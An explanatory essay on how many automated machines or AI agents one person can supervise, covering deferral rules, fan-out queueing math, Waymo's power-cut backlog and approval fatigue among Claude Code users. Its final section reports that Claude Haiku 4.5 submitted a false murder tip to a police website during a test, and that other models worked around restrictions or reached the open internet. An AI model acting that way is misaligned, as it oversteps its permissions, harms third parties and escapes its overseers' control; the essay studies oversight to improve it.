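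The formula assumes the check catches every failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. A task is therefore suited to delegation if the agent usually succeeds or its failures are quick to spot. Writing code might qualify despite the low success rate if an automatic test reveals most errors within minutes.

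A record of success by type of task is also more useful than a guess about one's own ability, which served people badly in the image experiments. But the record covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that this selection may have changed as the models improved. An agent might do worse on the tasks that researchers have kept. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that researchers who want a success rate of 80% have to choose much shorter tasks, of about 16 minutes at OpenAI. That estimate already allows for some failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests.

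### What deferral does to the remaining work

Fügener and colleagues hope that deferral will make work more interesting, since the machine takes the routine cases and leaves the challenging ones to the person. It could also make the work more tiring. A radiologist who reads 90% of children's elbow images correctly when they are mixed with easy wrist images may do worse after reading only elbows all morning, and the rule for assigning cases will then overestimate her accuracy. Easy cases also provide practice, so removing them may add to the loss of skill that automation can cause.

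Sorting also changes what people expect to find. If 87% of the cancers found in MASAI's AI group again had a score of 10, radiologists found cancer in about one woman in 18 on the high-risk list and one in 1,100 on the low-risk list. Someone who has read hundreds of low-risk images without finding anything has little reason to search the next one carefully, and automation bias would make them even less careful. The trial's results include any such lapses during its 20 months, but radiologists may become less careful over years of reading sorted lists.

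A rule trained on old cases can also fail when the cases change. Suppose the hospital in the X-ray example buys a new scanner, and the machine's error rate on clear wrists rises from 1% to 10% while its confidence stays high. These images now cost an average of £100 each when the machine reads them and £30 when a radiologist does, but the old rule still sends them to the machine. At 1,000 images a week, this costs the hospital an extra £70,000 a week, and no radiologist notices because none of them sees the images.

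The hospital could send a radiologist a random 2% of the images that the machine would normally keep. That would cost £400 a week for 20 images. The radiologist would find about two errors a week instead of one every five weeks, so the hospital would probably notice the problem within a month.

A rule that sends an AI's low-confidence cases to people can still work after the inputs change. When Fügener and colleagues reduced the resolution of their photographs, the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. Passing low-confidence images to people still raised joint accuracy to about 63%, and at nearly every confidence threshold they tried, the combination did better than the AI or the people alone. The AI's confidence must still have been lower on many of the images it got wrong.

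Even a machine whose confidence falls when it should can defer more cases than a person can handle at once. If the new scanner makes it pass on 300 images in a morning instead of 30, the rule still prices the radiologist's time at £20 an image, even though she can't read them all that morning. Each extra image delays another patient's result, so the price should rise as the queue grows.

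## One person supervising many machines

Anyone who supervises several drones, driverless taxis or AI agents can face the same kind of queue as the radiologist. To work out how many machines one person can supervise, an employer must know how often each machine needs help, how long the help takes and what happens to a machine while it waits.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is robotics researchers' term for the number of machines one person can run at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) starts from the usual estimate, which is calculated from two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person then takes to get it working properly again.

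Suppose a delivery robot works for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help. Its full cycle lasts 11 minutes. In that time the operator can give a minute to each of 11 robots, and gets back to the first one just as it needs help again:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Here that is 10 / 1 + 1 = 11. The "+ 1" is the robot that the operator is helping at the moment.

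In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) divided the time a machine spends doing useful work after a command by the interaction time. By this measure, the robot being helped counts only if it keeps working. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, but the driver can hardly neglect it, so one person drives one car. If a delivery robot stands still during its minute of help, at most ten of the 11 robots are working at once.

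Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a simulated robot alone until it got stuck or reached its goal, but the results were much too high. Videos showed that users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy commands because they didn't trust it with long ones. Fan-out therefore depends on how far people trust a machine as well as on what it can do.

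Interaction time also varies. Before giving a command, the operator has to pick a robot, recall what it was doing and work out a solution. The first two steps probably take longer when there are more robots to choose from.

### Adding the waits

A robot may have to wait before it gets any help. The operator may be busy with another robot, or may not have noticed that this one has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell added both waits to the estimate:

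fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait in the queue + wait to be noticed) + 1

They counted the time needed to regain the picture, after switching from one machine to another, as part of the interaction time. With invented figures for the delivery robots, the estimate falls quickly:

| What the estimate includes | Minutes from needing help to working again | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|
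| Solving the problem (1 min) | 1.0 | 11 |
| Also regaining the picture (0.5 min) | 1.5 | 7 |
| Also waiting in the queue (0.5 min) | 2.0 | 6 |
| Also waiting to be noticed (1 min) | 3.0 | 4 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking targets on a schedule. Each person used one of four planning aids. The simplest was a table of times, and the most automated was a level 6 system that armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

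An intervention took 81.5 seconds on average. A drone that had to queue waited 35.0 seconds, but a drone whose problem the operator had overlooked waited 263.7 seconds. Including these waits lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, by 36% with the level 6 system and by as much as 67% with a less automated aid.

One of the aids, which predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, seems to have backfired. The people who had it spent so long perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed their attention. Only three people used each aid, though, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the figures in seconds don't apply to real drones.

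The lower estimate of four is roughly how many robots can get help soon enough. The operator in the example has time for more than four, because a robot doesn't take up the operator's time while it waits. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

### Why averages mislead

The estimate of 11 robots assumes that they take turns perfectly. Real robots get stuck at random, so the operator is sometimes idle and sometimes has three of them waiting. A standard queueing model shows the effect. If working times and helping times vary randomly around their averages (following exponential distributions), the chance that *n* out of *N* robots need help at the same moment is proportional to

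*N*! / (*N* − *n*)! × (interaction time / neglect time)ⁿ

For robots that work for ten minutes on average and need one minute of help, this gives:

| Robots | Operator busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 27% | 0.3 min |
| 8 | 66% | 59% | 1.1 min |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 2.1 min |

With 11 robots, the average robot spends twice as long waiting for help as getting it, even though the operator is idle 16% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That would limit this operator to eight robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots and also found evidence that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

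Employers can reduce random waits by pooling staff, because one person's rush often coincides with a colleague's quiet spell. Pooling doesn't help much when a single event makes all the machines need attention at once.

A team of ten people who can each answer two requests a minute might supervise a fleet that normally sends ten a minute. If requests rise to 30 a minute for half an hour one evening, the team can answer only 20 a minute, so 300 requests are waiting by the end. A machine that joins the queue then waits 15 minutes, and clearing the backlog takes another half hour. Averaged over the whole day, demand is only 10.4 requests a minute, about half of what the team can handle.

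### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

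Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit traffic lights that day. Their requests to staff came so close together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It hasn't published the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell by how much demand exceeded the staff's capacity.

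Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is partly right, because each car did what its designers intended, but the rule that produced the requests was in the cars' software, and Waymo's main remedy was to change that software. The cars now receive information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

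This remedy lengthens the neglect time, which helps most when many problems occur at once, but it also means that a person no longer checks some crossings. The company could instead have hired more staff, but most of them would have had little to do on an ordinary day.

According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. Remote staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent, as the fan-out formula does. If a car at the front of a jam is 200th in the queue for help, answering requests in order of arrival can leave the whole street stuck.

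### How many people companies use

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for about 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. The assistants answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice.

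If each request takes 30 seconds (an invented figure) and staff are busy 70% of the time, one person can handle 43 cars if each car sends a request about every half hour. If a power cut made each car need help after five minutes, the basic formula would give a fan-out of only 11 cars per person.

Real figures for such a calculation aren't public. Senator Edward Markey's office asked seven American companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo has 70 assistants on duty around the clock, who together work 11,760 hours a week, and its cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride takes at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time.

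The senator's report focuses more on network delays, which averaged between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds one way at the companies that gave a figure. Those delays matter when someone is steering remotely, as Tesla's staff may do at up to 10 miles an hour. A car that needs advice could wait hundreds of times longer for someone to become available, and the published figures don't include that wait.

In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) did not give the senator a response time or a ratio of staff to vehicles for Aurora's driverless trucks. He wrote that if a truck's request went unanswered, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This protects a single truck well, but the San Francisco jams show that it works less well when many vehicles stop in the same streets.

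If the car requests help itself, it avoids most of the wait for a person to notice the problem, but it must first detect that it needs help. The remote assistant who answers can also be wrong. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Missy Cummings, whose drone experiment showed how much the waits matter, now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. She told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that the power cut showed that companies' use of remote assistance needs to be regulated.

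In 2021 the NRC approved a plan by the reactor company NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small nuclear reactors from one control room. Dickerson and colleagues explain that in many designs the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor gets hotter, which prevents a runaway reaction and gives operators time to find the cause. In fan-out terms, this gives the reactor a long neglect time that doesn't depend on software, which makes it more feasible for one crew to run many reactors. But an earthquake or the loss of the power grid would affect all 12 reactors at once, which would be harder for the crew to handle than a fault in one reactor.

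Airliners normally have two pilots at the controls, but some manufacturers want to let one of them rest during the cruise, leaving one person at the controls. Research commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and published in 2025 did not sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe in current cockpits as having two. The remaining pilot might fall ill or doze off, and would have nobody to cross-check their actions.

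A resting colleague can help only after waking up, reaching the seat and understanding the situation. The captain of Air France 447 returned too late to prevent the stall. That flight had two co-pilots at the controls while he was away, and the proposal would leave only one pilot there.

### Three ways to supervise a software agent

People can run several AI agents at once and choose how closely to supervise each one. They can approve every action, watch and interrupt, or review the work afterwards. The following comparison uses a hypothetical agent that acts every 30 seconds. Approving an action takes 10 seconds, and reviewing an hour of work takes 10 minutes.

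| Method | Operator's time per hour of agent work | Basic fan-out | When the operator can find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 20 min | 4 | Before it takes effect |
| Watch and interrupt | 60 min | 1 | Seconds or minutes afterwards |
| Review afterwards | 10 min | 7 | Up to an hour afterwards, plus any wait for the review |

Approval takes a third of the time that watching does and can stop an error before it causes harm, so it appears to be the best option. But if the operator needs another 20 seconds to recall what each agent is doing, the fan-out for approval drops from four to two. The table is also based on the assumption that a person who looks at an error recognises it.

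Anthropic tested that assumption for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

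An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, even though the commands were on the screen and clearly dangerous. Using both the check and a human approver would have raised the total only to just under 90%.

These results call for caution because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real programmer. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is what vigilance research would predict, and it makes approving every action a weak safeguard for long tasks.

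In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default. The check allows most actions and blocks those it classes as risky, and the agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to requesting approval for each action. The user gets far fewer requests, which leaves more time for each one. Users seem to think harder about larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, although some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than errors.

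### What experienced users do

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), dates from when Claude Code still required approval for each action by default. New users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work that follows one message from the user.

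Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it than someone who has switched approval off and can only interrupt. The higher interruption rate among experienced users therefore doesn't show that they are more vigilant, and the study doesn't show what share of the agent's errors either group caught. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

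Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over several months. Better models or less attentive users could each explain the drop. Researchers would have to insert known errors to tell these explanations apart, as Anthropic did in its test of approvals.

Some users hardly watch their agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest stretches of unsupervised work exceeded 40 minutes. A programmer who runs five agents for that long will in practice review most of the work after it is done.

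### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models shows how late such a review can come. On 18 July, in an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model submitted the page's form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page didn't describe any suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

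Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the AI model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip never reached investigators, but only because the website had marked it as spam.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A reviewer who compared the model's actions with those instructions might have found nothing wrong. By contrast, most of the other cases in Anthropic's report involved what the company calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping, according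 to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

People can't read all the records that large automated systems produce. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts while investigating models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person would need about eight million hours to read them at one minute each. Software therefore has to screen the transcripts first, and people miss whatever it doesn't flag.

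A late review also lets an automated process repeat its mistakes. If an automated test visited 100 pages a day and submitted something false on 1% of them, it would send 72 false submissions in 72 days. Checking a random sample of each day's work would shorten the delay. A reviewer who checked 20 random pages a day and recognised every false submission would have a 76% chance of finding at least one within a week.

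Even a daily check comes too late for an irreversible action. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file the next morning, but by then a detective may already have received a false tip. This favours reviewing reversible work afterwards and requiring approval before the few actions that affect other people, such as submitting a form to a public body. After the incidents, Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such submissions even if nobody would have noticed them in time.
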